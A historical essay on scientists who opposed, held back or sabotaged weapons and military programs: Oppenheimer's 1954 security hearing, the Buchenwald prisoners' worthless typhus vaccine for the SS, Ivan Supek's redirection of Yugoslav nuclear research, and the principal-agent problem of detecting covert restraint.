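A three-man board, chaired by the former Army secretary Gordon Gray, heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Oppenheimer called 32 witnesses and the Commission called eight. Gray and the businessman Thomas Morgan voted against restoring his clearance, and the chemist Ward Evans dissented. The five commissioners voted four to one against him on 29 June.

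| Judges | Clearance | Hydrogen bomb charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan | Refuse | Rejected the specific charges but criticized his lack of enthusiasm, and thought opposition had delayed the start of a concerted effort |
| Evans | Restore | He did not hinder the bomb |
| Commissioners Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell | Refuse | Gave no weight to his opinions in the 1949 debate |
| Commissioner Murray | Refuse | Found errors of judgment, but no grounds for refusing clearance |
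| Commissioner Smyth | Restore | The evidence did not support the charge in any way |

Of the eight judges, only Gray and Morgan openly counted Oppenheimer's stance on the hydrogen bomb against him. Their board had found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but Time reported that the two men worried he had "departed his role as scientific adviser" by using his influence in matters beyond technical judgment. Advisers do sometimes present political views as technical findings, and governments are right to watch for it. Oppenheimer's committee, however, had stated its moral objections openly and kept them largely separate from its account of how the weapon would work.

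The three commissioners in the majority wrote that the Gray board had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate, which is at best a generous description of its findings. The commissioners based their own decision on his character and associations, mainly a lie he had told in 1943. To shield his friend Haakon Chevalier, he had given an Army security officer a partly invented account of a Soviet attempt to get information from him. The Army had recorded the interview, so his questioners in 1954 could compare his testimony with what he had said then. They could make no such comparison for the hydrogen bomb, because nobody knew how the program would have gone if Oppenheimer had been more enthusiastic.

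Thomas Murray gave the clearest reasons for rejecting the hydrogen bomb charge, though he reached the harshest conclusion about Oppenheimer's loyalty. In a separate opinion in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1954), Murray argued that a government may judge what a citizen does or fails to do, but not what he thinks and feels. It can demand a scientist's service, but not that he be glad to give it. "Lack of enthusiasm is not a justiciable matter," he wrote. He called Oppenheimer disloyal for disregarding the security rules on whom he could associate with.

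Murray's distinction is sound in principle but difficult to apply. He did not think that freedom of opinion allowed anyone to block an established policy, so his defense of that freedom did not cover a scientist who deliberately held back work. But officials who see only a cool manner and modest results cannot easily tell such a scientist from one who dislikes the weapon and does his duty. The officials in Oppenheimer's case had unusually good means of finding out, but most of them eventually set the question aside.

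The commissioners also faced pressure from Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy indicated in June that he would not investigate if the Commission upheld the Gray board but might hold hearings if it cleared Oppenheimer.

On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision. Her public statement, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), said that the Commission had used a flawed process that violated its own regulations. Her order held that these failures had mattered to the fairness of the proceeding, but it did not address the merits of the case, so it gives no official answer on whether Oppenheimer slowed the hydrogen bomb. The better evidence from 1954 suggests that he did not, or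 that he slowed it by a few months at most.

### The cost to open dissenters

Oppenheimer gave his advice in writing, through the proper channel, to the officials who asked for it. Four years later, the government examined that advice as possible obstruction. Time reported that his lawyers asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh his enthusiasm for an official program. A protest in the July 1954 issue of Physics Today, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, warned that an adviser in this position would be tempted to give advice that was politically safe rather than technically valid.

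This would be a serious loss for a government that depends on experts. In 1949 Truman learned that eight of his leading advisers opposed the Super, heard their reasons, and overruled them. If such people expect punishment for frankness, they may keep their objections to themselves and take the job anyway. The government then has reluctant scientists inside the program and no longer knows who they are. Treating open dissent as hidden obstruction can therefore encourage the behavior the investigators feared.

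Oppenheimer spoke against the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue it, and the board counted that as opposition. He stopped after the decision, but his silence did not protect him. Gray and Morgan faulted him for not telling others that he had changed his position. Only active support would have satisfied them, and he could have given it only by feigning enthusiasm.

After Klaus Fuchs confessed to espionage in 1950, the FBI closely watched nuclear scientists who favored arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, and the Federation of American Scientists went into decline, according to von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). Oppenheimer never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. He continued to write and lecture about science and politics, but he declined to sign Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, according to Engelsberg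 Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer*. He also stayed away from the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

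## Secretly faulty work in the Buchenwald typhus vaccine laboratory

A group of prisoners in the Buchenwald concentration camp said that they knowingly supplied faulty typhus vaccine for more than a year to the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the camps and had its own combat units. After the war, several of them reported that nearly all of the vaccine was worthless. Nobody has shown that Landau, Heisenberg or Oppenheimer ever knowingly handed over faulty work. The Buchenwald case is the strongest reported case of hidden sabotage by scientific workers, although it involved a medical product for soldiers and not a weapon.

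### The laboratory in Block 50

The SS wanted the vaccine because lice were spreading typhus among German troops on the Eastern Front. According to the Buchenwald Memorial, Block 50 became the headquarters of the SS department for typhus and virus research in 1943. An SS doctor, Erwin Ding-Schuler, ran both the department and nearby Block 46, where his staff deliberately infected prisoners with typhus to test vaccines and drugs. Waitz and Ciepielowski, two prisoner doctors who published a paper on these experiments in 1946, put the number infected at 950. According to the Nuremberg trial record in the Mazal Library, the staff infected three to five prisoners a month solely to keep a supply of fresh infected blood.

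Sixty-five prisoners worked in Block 50, according to *Sabotage at the Buchenwald SS Hygiene Institute. Dr Marian Ciepielowski* (Kłodzinski, 1977). Marian Ciepielowski, a Polish doctor who had worked in a microbiology department in Kraków, managed production. Eugen Kogon, an Austrian journalist and a leader of the camp resistance, was Ding-Schuler's clerk. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish microbiologist who had made typhus vaccine in the Lwów ghetto, arrived via Auschwitz in December 1943. The Block 50 prisoners lived far better than others in the camp. They had their own beds and extra rations, and they cooked the rabbits left over from their work.

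Ding-Schuler had them use a method developed by Paul Giroud of the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The bacterium that causes typhus does not grow in a test tube, so Giroud grew it in the lungs of mice and rabbits. The workers in Block 50 used blood from the infected prisoners in Block 46 to infect guinea pigs, tried to pass the infection on to mice and rabbits, and then made vaccine from their lungs.

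### Two kinds of vaccine

In a January 1947 letter to his family, which Kłodzinski quotes, Ciepielowski wrote that the laboratory had made 600 liters of slightly bloodstained water with formalin for SS combat units. It had also made 7 liters of real vaccine, just over 1 percent of the total, for the staff and other prisoners. Officially, the fake was the normal vaccine and the real vaccine was a murky by-product for prisoners, so the SS had no reason to want it.

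A 1947 Polish magazine article claimed that about 30,000 SS men at the front received the 600 liters. That would be 20 milliliters each, several times the normal amount for a course of typhus injections. Either much of the fluid went unused or one of the figures is wrong.

*Typhus in Buchenwald* (Löwy, 2020) includes Fleck's account of how the sabotage began. Fleck said that no one in the laboratory was an expert on typhus until he came. He saw that the rabbits' lungs were infected with an unrelated germ, not typhus, and told his fellow prisoners. Together they decided to keep making the worthless preparation, along with enough real vaccine to appear successful.

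If Fleck was right, the prisoners first made a useless vaccine by mistake. Their work became sabotage when they learned that it was useless and kept delivering it. The bottles they filled just before and just after they found out may have been identical, in which case no chemist could have identified the sabotaged ones.

Kłodzinski credits Ciepielowski, whom he calls the brain behind the sabotage, and lists Fleck among the few others who knew. Popular accounts favor Fleck. Prabhu (2022), in *Vaccine subterfuge*, gives him a "ragtag team" of fellow conspirators, and Teo (2015), in *The Fantastic Laboratory of Dr. Weigl*, a review of a book about Fleck, describes Fleck's staff as incompetent. That seems unfair to Ciepielowski, though a good microbiologist could still have misidentified a typhus infection. The disagreement affects how much of the output counts as sabotage, because Ciepielowski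 had worked there for five months before Fleck arrived. Löwy also warns that Fleck shaped his 1946 version, in which the laboratory had collectively fooled itself, to support his theory that groups of researchers produce scientific facts together.

The 7 liters help answer whether the people accused of holding back, or credited with it, could have done more, which can't be answered in Landau's case. If that vaccine worked, the prisoners knew how to make it, though this doesn't prove that they could have made 600 liters.

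### Why the SS did not find out

Ding-Schuler had trained under Giroud, but Fleck called him an "ignoramus", and former prisoners said he could not grasp the details of production. He also depended on his staff for his scientific reputation. Kogon recalled that he and Ciepielowski wrote half a dozen papers on typhus, which Ding-Schuler published as his own. One paper reported finding no typhus bacteria in 10,000 smears, although the staff had examined only one smear. Ding-Schuler was also careless about what his papers revealed. *Before thalidomide* reports that in December 1943 a reviewer in the British medical journal *The Lancet* noticed that Ding-Schuler knew the exact day on which several hundred people had been infected, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

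Ding-Schuler became suspicious once, when he came across a paper by a Romanian scientist, Combiescu, who had found that typhus could not be passed to rabbits and mice from the brain of an infected guinea pig. Block 50 was using that route. Ciepielowski told Ding-Schuler that Combiescu was wrong and offered to write a paper proving it. Ding-Schuler agreed and published the paper under his own name in July 1944. He had let the people he suspected investigate themselves, and he now had a personal stake in their method. The army's typhus institute in Krakow had experts who could have checked the vaccine, but the army and the SS were rivals in this field.

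Only a small group knew the work was faulty, and most of the staff reportedly suspected nothing. Ordinary guards kept away because they feared infection, and Ding-Schuler and the prisoners encouraged this with warning signs and an extra barbed-wire fence.

Typhus deaths among vaccinated soldiers at the front would not have exposed the fraud either, because even a good vaccine did not save everyone. In the first large experiment at Buchenwald, in 1942, 2 of the 135 vaccinated prisoners died, as did 3 of the 10 unvaccinated prisoners. To detect a bad batch, the SS had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people who had faced the same exposure. It could hardly do this at the front, but it did so regularly in Block 46.

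Comparison tests were the main danger to the prisoners who made the vaccine. Fleck and others said they sent real vaccine for the control tests. In July 1944 the SS tested the Buchenwald vaccine on prisoners alongside an established one from Krakow, and the Buchenwald vaccine did well. Twenty-four people died in that series of tests. The saboteurs could not stop the tests, but their own safety depended on the result.

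They also had to be strict about any quality the SS could easily check. Fleck recalled rejecting a batch made by Alfred Balachowsky, a French entomologist in the laboratory, because it was not sterile. Contamination might have led the SS to examine the batch closely and discover that it was worthless.

### The accusation against Fleck

The historical dispute is mostly about Fleck's conduct. Eva Hedfors, in *Medical Science in the Light of the Holocaust* (2008), compared his 1946 article with other prisoners' accounts from that year and with four papers the German head of the typhus studies published between 1942 and 1945. She concluded that the work at Buchenwald was pseudoscience and that admirers built a myth around Fleck by reading him selectively. According to Löwy, Hedfors argued that the SS brought him there to test the blood of people infected in Block 46, not to make vaccine, and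 that this directly involved him in the experiments.

The test, the Weil-Felix reaction, detects antibodies that confirm typhus. Hedfors relied partly on another paper by Fleck, from 1946, which compared blood from 300 healthy people and 200 infected ones and mentioned work in Lwów, Auschwitz and Buchenwald. Löwy answers that Fleck had ample access to blood from healthy and infected people in Auschwitz, where he worked in a routine laboratory. She adds that any competent technician could do the test, so the SS had little need to send for a vaccine specialist. A large group of Fleck scholars also rejected Hedfors's charge.

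Her other source was Balachowsky. He told François Bayle, who published a book on the Nazi experiments in 1950, that Fleck had mentioned an unusual result to Ding-Schuler in July 1944, a reaction that had risen sharply by the third or fourth day of illness. Ding-Schuler then obtained permission to study this and infected 20 prisoners, of whom 19 died. Balachowsky had described the experiment at Nuremberg in 1946 without naming Fleck.

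Fleck learned of the accusation only in 1958. He replied that textbooks already mentioned such early reactions, and that they were so rare that no serologist would look for one in a group of 20. Waitz and Ciepielowski's observations partly support him. In their 14 cases the reaction usually rose between the eighth and tenth days, though they saw some high values on the fifth. But Fleck admitted that he might have mentioned an early reaction in conversation. This is plausible, because Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 1* records Kogon's testimony that Ding-Schuler had discussed methods of infection at length in front of specialists from Block 50. Fleck may have made a careless remark, but there is no good evidence that he proposed infecting anyone.

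His statements about the blood tests conflict. In 1945 he said that he had received numbered tubes of blood from Block 46, and that when a series of tubes ended, he knew the patient had died. In 1958 he said that a French prisoner, René Morat, had been responsible for the tests. Löwy suggests several explanations, including that he feared making his position worse, that his memory had changed, and that he did the tests only occasionally. She also suggests that in 1945 he may have presented other prisoners' observations as his own to strengthen his testimony. The earlier statement still deserves more weight, because he made it before anyone had accused him.

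Fleck could have sabotaged the vaccine even if he did test the blood. Prisoners in Block 50 survived by showing they were useful, and someone secretly ruining one product had even more reason to do his other tasks well.

### Support beyond the survivors' word

| Part of the story | Other support |
|---|---|
| Block 50 made typhus vaccine under Ding-Schuler | Nuremberg trial evidence |
| The laboratory could make vaccine that worked | The SS test of July 1944 |
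| Prisoners wrote Ding-Schuler's papers | The papers exist, but only the prisoners say who wrote them |
| Fleck destroyed a batch | Balachowsky's diary |
| Most of the vaccine was worthless | A secondhand story about a drug company |
| The makers knew it was worthless | None |

In February 1945, Balachowsky noted in his diary that Fleck had broken a ten-liter flask, at a loss of 10,000 Reichsmarks. Fleck could not have known of this diary when he described the incident in 1958, so the entry is good confirmation that it happened, though it does not confirm Fleck's reason for breaking the flask. Balachowsky seems to have regretted the loss, which suggests that he either did not know about the sabotage or was careful about what he wrote down.

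The 1947 magazine article that gave the figure of 30,000 men also reported that a large German drug company asked Ciepielowski for help after the war because its laboratories could not produce vaccine by the method in Ding-Schuler's paper. If this is true, the published method did not work. But the article, as Kłodzinski quotes it, does not name the company, and the company's failure would not show what the prisoners knew. Neither Kłodzinski nor Löwy mentions a test of any bottle that reached the troops.

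The SS test of July 1944 is consistent with the survivors' account, but also with all the vaccine having been good. The survivors had a motive to claim sabotage, because otherwise they had spent the war protecting SS soldiers from disease. But men of different nationalities and political views gave the same basic account, and Ciepielowski gave it in a private letter. They had worked together, so they were not fully independent witnesses. The sabotage probably happened, but its scale is uncertain, and Löwy doubts that historians can ever establish exactly what went on in Block 50.

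The faulty vaccine's effect on the war is unknown but probably small. The army's institute in Krakow alone made more than three million doses of typhus vaccine, so 30,000 unprotected men would have been a small share of the German forces.

### Prisoners and salaried scientists

Beria understood his program no better than Ding-Schuler understood the vaccine laboratory, but parallel teams checked some of the program's work. The American and German programs also had people who could review results. A saboteur in any of these three programs would have had to deceive other experts as well as an official.

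A bomb is also harder to fake than a vaccine. When a vaccine fails, the evidence is spread over thousands of men who may have fallen ill anyway, while everyone involved in a bomb test sees whether the bomb explodes. A weapons laboratory cannot reassure its supervisor with a small working sample, as Block 50 did, because nothing below the critical mass explodes. Faulty measurements or calculations early in the work would be easier to hide, but a colleague may repeat them, as Hanle did with Bothe's graphite measurements.

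The largest difference is in the scientists' own situation. The prisoners were working for an enemy who might kill them whatever they did. Kogon testified that in 1943 the SS nearly executed Ciepielowski on suspicion of a plot and killed other Poles accused with him. Fleck was also risking the life of his teenage son, who was with him in the laboratory, but obedience would not have made either of them safe. A salaried scientist usually works for his own country, among colleagues who believe in the project and may report him. He has a career to protect, and he may think it wrong to give his country's soldiers equipment that will fail. If he objects to the weapon, he can often resign, as Rotblat did, which is much easier than keeping up a technical fraud for more than a year.

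## Steering research elsewhere in Tito's Yugoslavia

A research director who dislikes weapons work can hold it back without faking anything through redirection, which means using control over hiring, training and projects to move people and money toward work of little use for a weapon. Ivan Supek, a Croatian physicist who took his doctorate under Heisenberg in 1940, later said he had run the nuclear institute in Zagreb this way. Officials knew that the institute studied theory, because Supek had asked them to allow it. He is very unlikely to have told them that he wanted to keep it out of bomb work.

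### The theory institute in Zagreb

Supek had earned the trust of Tito's government. The Gestapo had briefly jailed him as a student in Germany, and he had helped Tito's Partisans during the war. In 1950 officials told him he would head the Rudjer Bošković Institute, the country's third nuclear institute. The other two worked on applications of nuclear energy, but Supek persuaded the government to let his concentrate on theoretical physics and elementary particles. The political scientist Hymans (2011) writes in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that Supek wanted to shelter the institute and its scientists from demands to work on a bomb.

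Redirection leaves no faulty result for a rival to find, and its effects last, because a particle theorist needs years to become a reactor designer. But superiors can see what an institute is working on and order it to change. In 1955 Tito's officials pressed Supek to make nuclear energy the focus in Zagreb too. They used foreign fellowships to draw his best young colleagues into applied subjects. They also gave his institute a task that had belonged to the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, designing a graphite reactor that could have produced plutonium. Supek objected, and so did Anton Peterlin, the director in Ljubljana, though Peterlin may have objected partly because he was losing the project.

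Hymans writes that the design work "did not get very far". This is the closest thing to evidence that Supek slowed the weapons program, but Hymans gives no source for it. Even if Hymans is right, Supek may not have stalled in 1955. After five years on theory, the institute would have struggled to design a reactor even under the most willing director, so Supek's choice in 1950 could have caused the delay by itself.

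The evidence for Supek's motive is also thin. Hymans relies on a newspaper interview from 1990, four decades after the institute opened, when a physicist had good reason to be proud of having avoided bomb work. Supek was a theorist, and he might have wanted an institute for theory even if nobody had mentioned a bomb. Either motive would have led him to set up the same institute, so its founding is not evidence for one over the other.

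There is better evidence that Supek opposed the government's nuclear policy. In an interview published in 2002, he recalled that in 1956 he and Peterlin had fought the import of Soviet reactors on the scientific council of the Federal Nuclear Energy Commission, which ran the program. Police informers' reports from the time offer some support. *Stevan Dedijer in the Documents of the State Security Service* (Bondžić and Previšić, 2025) describes one from 1960, in which Stevan Dedijer, the former director at Vinča, was spreading the news that Supek was unhappy with the commission's poor work. In another, from 1964, Dedijer had heard that Supek was resisting Belgrade's position. These reports are hearsay, and part of what they contain came from Supek himself, but they do not depend on his memory decades later. However, they do not show that he objected to a bomb. By Dedijer's account, Supek also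 complained that Belgrade favored Vinča over Zagreb and Ljubljana, a complaint any director in Zagreb might have made.

The institute did some work of military interest. Potter and colleagues write that scientists in Zagreb used a small cyclotron to study electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium. They do not say how much of this work took place while Supek was director.

### Supek's foreign allies

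Supek relied on his reputation abroad as well as on concealment. In an essay in a 1972 book, he explained that he had used his "international fame" to make it hard for Aleksandar Ranković, the secret police chief who headed the commission, to get rid of him completely. His allies abroad included Victor Weisskopf, who directed the European physics laboratory CERN in the early 1960s, and Paolo Budinich, who was setting up an international center for theoretical physics in Trieste. He also attended the Pugwash conferences. Supek could be less useful to the state than Landau, who had protected himself by contributing to the bomb project, because Supek's protection came from people whom Ranković did not control.

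Supek was only partly protected. He lost the directorship in 1958, but this is weak evidence that anyone had caught him stalling, because Ranković replaced the directors of all three institutes around that time. Supek kept his seat on the scientific council and continued to oppose the government's nuclear plans there until 1962. After Tito purged Ranković in 1966, Supek became a popular hero for having opposed the Kalna uranium mine and mill, which had cost a great deal and produced very little. By then he was publicly criticizing how the government spent its nuclear budget, which took courage but was no longer covert restraint.

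### Dedijer's open criticism

Dedijer came to Vinča to speed up work on the bomb. He had studied physics at Princeton, edited a Communist newspaper in Pittsburgh and served in the war as an American general's bodyguard. According to his memoirs, two of Tito's closest colleagues recruited him in 1949, and one of them said that Yugoslavia must have the bomb even if it cost half the national income every year. His job was to supervise the institute's founder, Pavle Savić, who had allegedly promised a bomb and was stalling.

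In the summer of 1950, Dedijer reported to the party's Central Committee that Savić was avoiding the institute's main task. As Dedijer came to know the program, he found other causes for its slow progress, including feuds among the scientists, poor organization, heavy secrecy and the country's weak industry. These findings weaken what might otherwise be rare evidence from the time that a scientist was covertly holding back a bomb. In May 1953, Dedijer, Savić and Robert Walen, a Dutch-born physicist at Vinča, signed a memorandum to Tito and other leaders.

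Potter and colleagues emphasize that this memorandum listed atomic weapons as the first of the program's two goals and asked the leaders to lift the secrecy that was hampering the work. Bondžić and Previšić emphasize its reasons why a bomb was not yet possible, especially the shortage of uranium ore, and its advice to concentrate on basic research and the economy. Someone trying to talk the government out of a bomb might have given that advice, but would have had no reason to ask the leaders to lift the secrecy. The three men probably meant what they wrote, and the delays that Dedijer had taken for stalling in 1950 may have come from a shortage of uranium and trained people.

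Dedijer lost his post in 1954 after siding with Milovan Djilas, a party leader whom Tito had expelled from the Central Committee for criticizing the system. Supek then gave him a place in Zagreb, in 1955 according to Hymans and in May 1956 according to the police file. In September 1957 Dedijer published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists arguing that science in poor countries could not develop properly without free criticism. The article did not mention Yugoslavia, but he lost his job at the end of that month. He told a colleague, who was a police informer, that the director was "shaking" when he handed over the notice and called it an order from Belgrade.

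In 1958 Dedijer attacked the nuclear ambitions of developing countries in a second Bulletin article. In 1960 he compared national science policies in Nature and ranked Yugoslavia near the bottom. By his own count, the authorities refused him a passport twelve times. They let him leave in 1961, after Niels Bohr helped and the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, appealed directly to Tito, and he settled in Sweden.

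Dedijer's opposition is much easier to establish than Supek's because he published it under his own name. But he had no part in running the program when he wrote the articles, so he could only try to persuade people. Supek still had a seat on the council and, for part of that time, ran an institute. Supek's foreign friends also made it harder to remove him from the commission, while Dedijer's only got him out of the country.

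### The order of 1974

In early June 1974, less than a month after India's nuclear test, the army summoned fewer than 20 people, including the heads of the main nuclear institutes, to a secret meeting at its headquarters. Tito had decided to build a bomb, and according to Potter and colleagues, military officers passed on the instructions. The institute heads were to name the scientists who should take part. Everyone signed a promise of secrecy.

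Ivo Slaus, a co-author of that account, attended as acting director of the Zagreb institute. In emails to Hymans in October 2009, he called the order a "megalomaniac idea" or, more likely, a diplomatic "bluff". Hymans draws on those emails when he writes that the scientists made a show of agreeing but few did the work. Hymans's account of what the scientists privately intended therefore depends on one participant's memory 35 years later.

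Accounts of what Slaus himself did also differ. In Hymans's version, he left within a month for a long-planned research stay in Washington. In the article Slaus co-wrote in 2000, he withdrew only after a second meeting in late December, partly because he opposed the plans and partly because the institute had a new director. He could have gone to Washington and come back for the second meeting, but the trip was not a protest against the order if he had planned it beforehand.

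Scientists who agree to work on a bomb and then do little are withholding effort, which is safer when everyone does it because no eager colleague makes the others look slow. But the Yugoslav scientists were covertly restraining the program only if they believed that Tito wanted a bomb. If they thought he was bluffing, they were giving him what they assumed he wanted, the appearance of a program.

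A lack of money and of pressure could also explain the slow progress. Potter and colleagues have no firsthand information for 1975 to 1981, but infer from the state of the program in 1981 that it had received few resources. They also describe recruits of uneven quality, modest deadlines and no serious consequences for missing them. Even scientists who wanted the bomb might have achieved little under these conditions.

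The work became more serious after 1982, when Admiral Branko Mamula, the new defense secretary, took it up. He had two linked programs, one for the bomb and a nominally civilian one to supply the plutonium. The Zagreb institute now studied neutron sources, the devices that start the chain reaction in an implosion bomb. Fewer than ten people worked on this, and only two of them knew it was for a weapon, so the others could not have held back for reasons of conscience. Whatever Supek had done to keep the institute out of such work in the 1950s no longer protected it once other people ran it.

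In Ljubljana, the managers of the Jožef Stefan Institute appear to have used money from both programs mainly to buy equipment for research unrelated to weapons. However, Potter and colleagues call their knowledge of Ljubljana sketchy, and scientists who simply wanted better equipment would have done the same.

### Foreign ties and the loss of scientists

Hymans uses Yugoslavia to challenge the common view that help with civilian nuclear research brings a country closer to a bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union and several European states gave Yugoslavia reactors, equipment and training, and this help also gave its scientists reputations and friends abroad. Such a physicist loses more by doing secret work that he cannot publish and that his foreign colleagues despise. He can protest more safely, because people abroad will notice if the state punishes him, and he can leave more easily,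 because foreign laboratories already know his work. In Hirschman's terms, loyalty becomes less attractive, and voice and exit become easier.

Hymans supports the argument with figures on departures.

| Group | Departures |
|---|---|
| Seven men who led one of the three institutes in the first decade | By 1961 six had resigned and four had left the country; the seventh resigned and left in 1964 |
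| Scientific staff at Vinča, 1968 | 20 percent were working abroad |
| The most highly qualified metallurgists, 1970 | 34 percent were working abroad |
| Yugoslav scientists of all kinds | 1,384 left from 1968 to 1973, and about 3,000 more in the next ten years |

The loss of senior nuclear scientists is the most persuasive evidence, because the country had so few of them. The later figures are harder to interpret because the government relaxed its limits on emigration around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966. Many people would have left then regardless of their foreign ties. Most of the 440 scientists who trained abroad in the 1950s came home.

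Few of these people seem to have left to stop a bomb. Peterlin left after losing a political struggle at his institute. Bogdan Povh, a physicist in Ljubljana, left for Germany on a tourist visa because a new director would not let him attend foreign conferences. Jovan Jovanovich stayed in North America because he saw that people who returned did not get leading jobs. These scientists may have damaged the program more than Supek did, although they were only looking after their careers.

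Hymans writes that problems of organization and management were "the primary reason" the program fell so far short, and that foreign ties made the decline steeper and harder to reverse. This limits any credit due to Supek, since a program so badly run would probably have failed even without his resistance.

Hymans expanded the argument in a 2012 book, which he discussed with McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, doubted that the Yugoslav pattern was common. He counted ten states with similarly weak institutions that had pursued the bomb, and he struggled to think of another in which foreign help had driven scientists away and slowed the work. He argued that India had clearly benefited from such help. As Fuhrmann acknowledged, he had a stake in the question because his own book argued that civilian nuclear assistance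 encourages the spread of weapons.

Hymans replied that India had unusually strong institutions for a developing country. He also said that Fuhrmann had overstated Hymans's own claim, which was that badly managed programs gain less from foreign help than well-managed ones and may even suffer from it. He cited supporting statistical work by Alexander Montgomery. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it makes Yugoslavia less useful as a guide to other countries. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, pointed out that it is hard to know whether the emigrants left for professional reasons or for a better standard of living, neither of which would make their departure a form of restraint.

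### How far the program got

The historian Miljković (2021), in *Tito's Proliferation Puzzle*, rates the program's technical achievements more highly. He writes that by the mid-1960s Yugoslavia had mastered every step from mining uranium to producing weapons-grade plutonium, though only on a small scale. It had secretly drawn up three plans for a bomb in the late 1950s, and it pursued the plutonium route as the fastest and cheapest. Miljković thinks security concerns were the main reason Yugoslavia sought nuclear weapons and later abandoned the effort, which would mean the leaders' fears mattered more than their scientists' reluctance.

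Miljković also criticizes Hymans for lacking proper evidence from Yugoslavia. The criticism is fair about Supek, because Hymans relies heavily on what Supek later said and wrote. They disagree less about the program's technical progress. Both report that Vinča extracted its first small quantities of plutonium in 1966, but Hymans puts more weight on how far this was from a bomb. Miljković calls the revival after 1974 "highly ineffective", which fits Slaus's account but does not show that the scientists' reluctance was the cause.

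If Miljković is right about the 1960s, Supek's resistance in Zagreb did not keep Yugoslavia from learning to make plutonium. The government also had an institute at Vinča, with a research reactor built with Soviet help, and Norwegian training in extracting plutonium from used fuel. At most, Supek delayed a larger, domestically designed source of plutonium, and even that delay may not have mattered. Dragoslav Popović, a physicist from Vinča, told Hymans in 2009 that a "highest-level order" in 1961 had abruptly ended talks about a reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Hymans thinks the order came from Tito. If so, Tito would probably have shelved a finished design from Zagreb as well.

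## Whether a few scientists can slow a whole program

Supek's case suggests that the effect of restraint depends less on a scientist's intention than on the program around him. Someone else may be able to do his work, or the program may be failing for unrelated reasons.

### What an employer cannot see

Economists call the basic difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a government, hires an agent, such as a physicist, to do something it cannot do itself. The government cannot see how hard the physicist works and does not know everything he knows. When he reports that a method has failed, the government cannot easily tell whether the method was bad or he wanted it to fail.

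A common remedy is to reward or punish results rather than effort. Soviet scientists seem to have believed that Beria did this. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview, Holloway repeats a story that Beria had listed the punishments each scientist would receive if the first test failed. After it succeeded, he supposedly crossed out "execution" and wrote "Hero of Socialist Labor". Nobody has found the list and Holloway doubts it existed, but he thinks the story shows how much the scientists felt was at stake in the test.

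Rewarding results works better on people who build weapons than on people who advise about them. If a state follows advice not to start a program, there will be no test that could prove the advice wrong, unless another country builds the bomb.

Kampani, in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, argues that leaders find it harder to appraise experts than to motivate them. They can inspire or bribe a physicist without knowing any physics, but they need other experts to tell them whether his work is good. Secrecy makes this worse because the institutions that normally check government projects can't oversee a clandestine program. For example, when Beria visited the first Soviet reactor, according to PBS, he was unimpressed by an instrument reading that had gone off the scale and asked to go closer to the reactor. Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous, which made him more suspicious.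 Beria would have been unable to tell an honest safety warning from an attempt to hide a fake.

Threats may affect how hard people work less than the principal-agent model predicts. In *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates (1997) used surveys, observational studies, administrative records and computer simulations to study why American federal, state and local officials work, shirk or undermine policy. They found that supervisors' power to coerce had little to do with how hard officials worked. The nature of the job, fellow employees and the members of the public they dealt with mattered more. These officials risked their jobs at most, so the finding may not apply to people who feared execution. But colleagues probably influenced weapons scientists too, and in most weapons laboratories those colleagues wanted the weapon to work.

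Colleagues can also notice shirking that a supervisor misses. *Worker Responses to Shirking Under Shared Capitalism*, by Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, draws on a national survey and a survey of workers at more than 300 sites in 14 companies. Most workers said they could tell when a fellow employee was shirking, and many said they would speak to that person or report them. All 14 companies tied some pay to the group's results, so workers had a reason to care whether others shirked. Soviet prizes for successful projects gave physicists a similar reason. But workers may overestimate how much shirking they detect, since they never learn about the cases they miss. Slow work on a production line is also easier to notice than a theorist withholding an idea.

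Reports from colleagues are useful only if officials can tell which ones to believe. The secret police placed a representative in each Soviet nuclear plant as a kind of deputy director. Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he once sat next to one of these men at a banquet. The man said he received a great many letters about Khariton but believed none of them. Khariton was Jewish, had studied in Cambridge and had a mother in Jerusalem, so he was an easy target for accusations under Stalin. With so many false or malicious letters, officials might have ignored a true one about deliberately slow work, so the state needed a way to check the work itself.

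### Slack and second routes

Delaying one task does not always delay the program. Suppose a group plans to finish designing a detonator six months before the rest of the project needs it. Those six months are slack. If someone in the group delays the design by four months, the program loses no time, and if he delays it by nine, the program loses only the three months that exceed the slack.

A scientist who wants to slow a program therefore has to work on a task with little slack, but he may not know which tasks those are, because few people in a secret program see the whole schedule. Managers can also move people to a task that falls behind, so the real delay may be shorter than calculated.

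Early in the Soviet project, uranium was scarcer than theoretical ideas. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to occupied Germany to look for uranium and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov said the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If the two men had quietly left the oxide there, they might have delayed that reactor more than any theorist could have. But the first bomb would not necessarily have been a year late too, because Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany in 1946 and the later stages of the project may have had some slack.

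A scientist's power to slow a weapons program depends on how hard it is to replace that person's knowledge or work. Khariton and Kikoin were briefly hard to replace because they were in the right town. Having a second team, source or method that can do or check the same work reduces this power.

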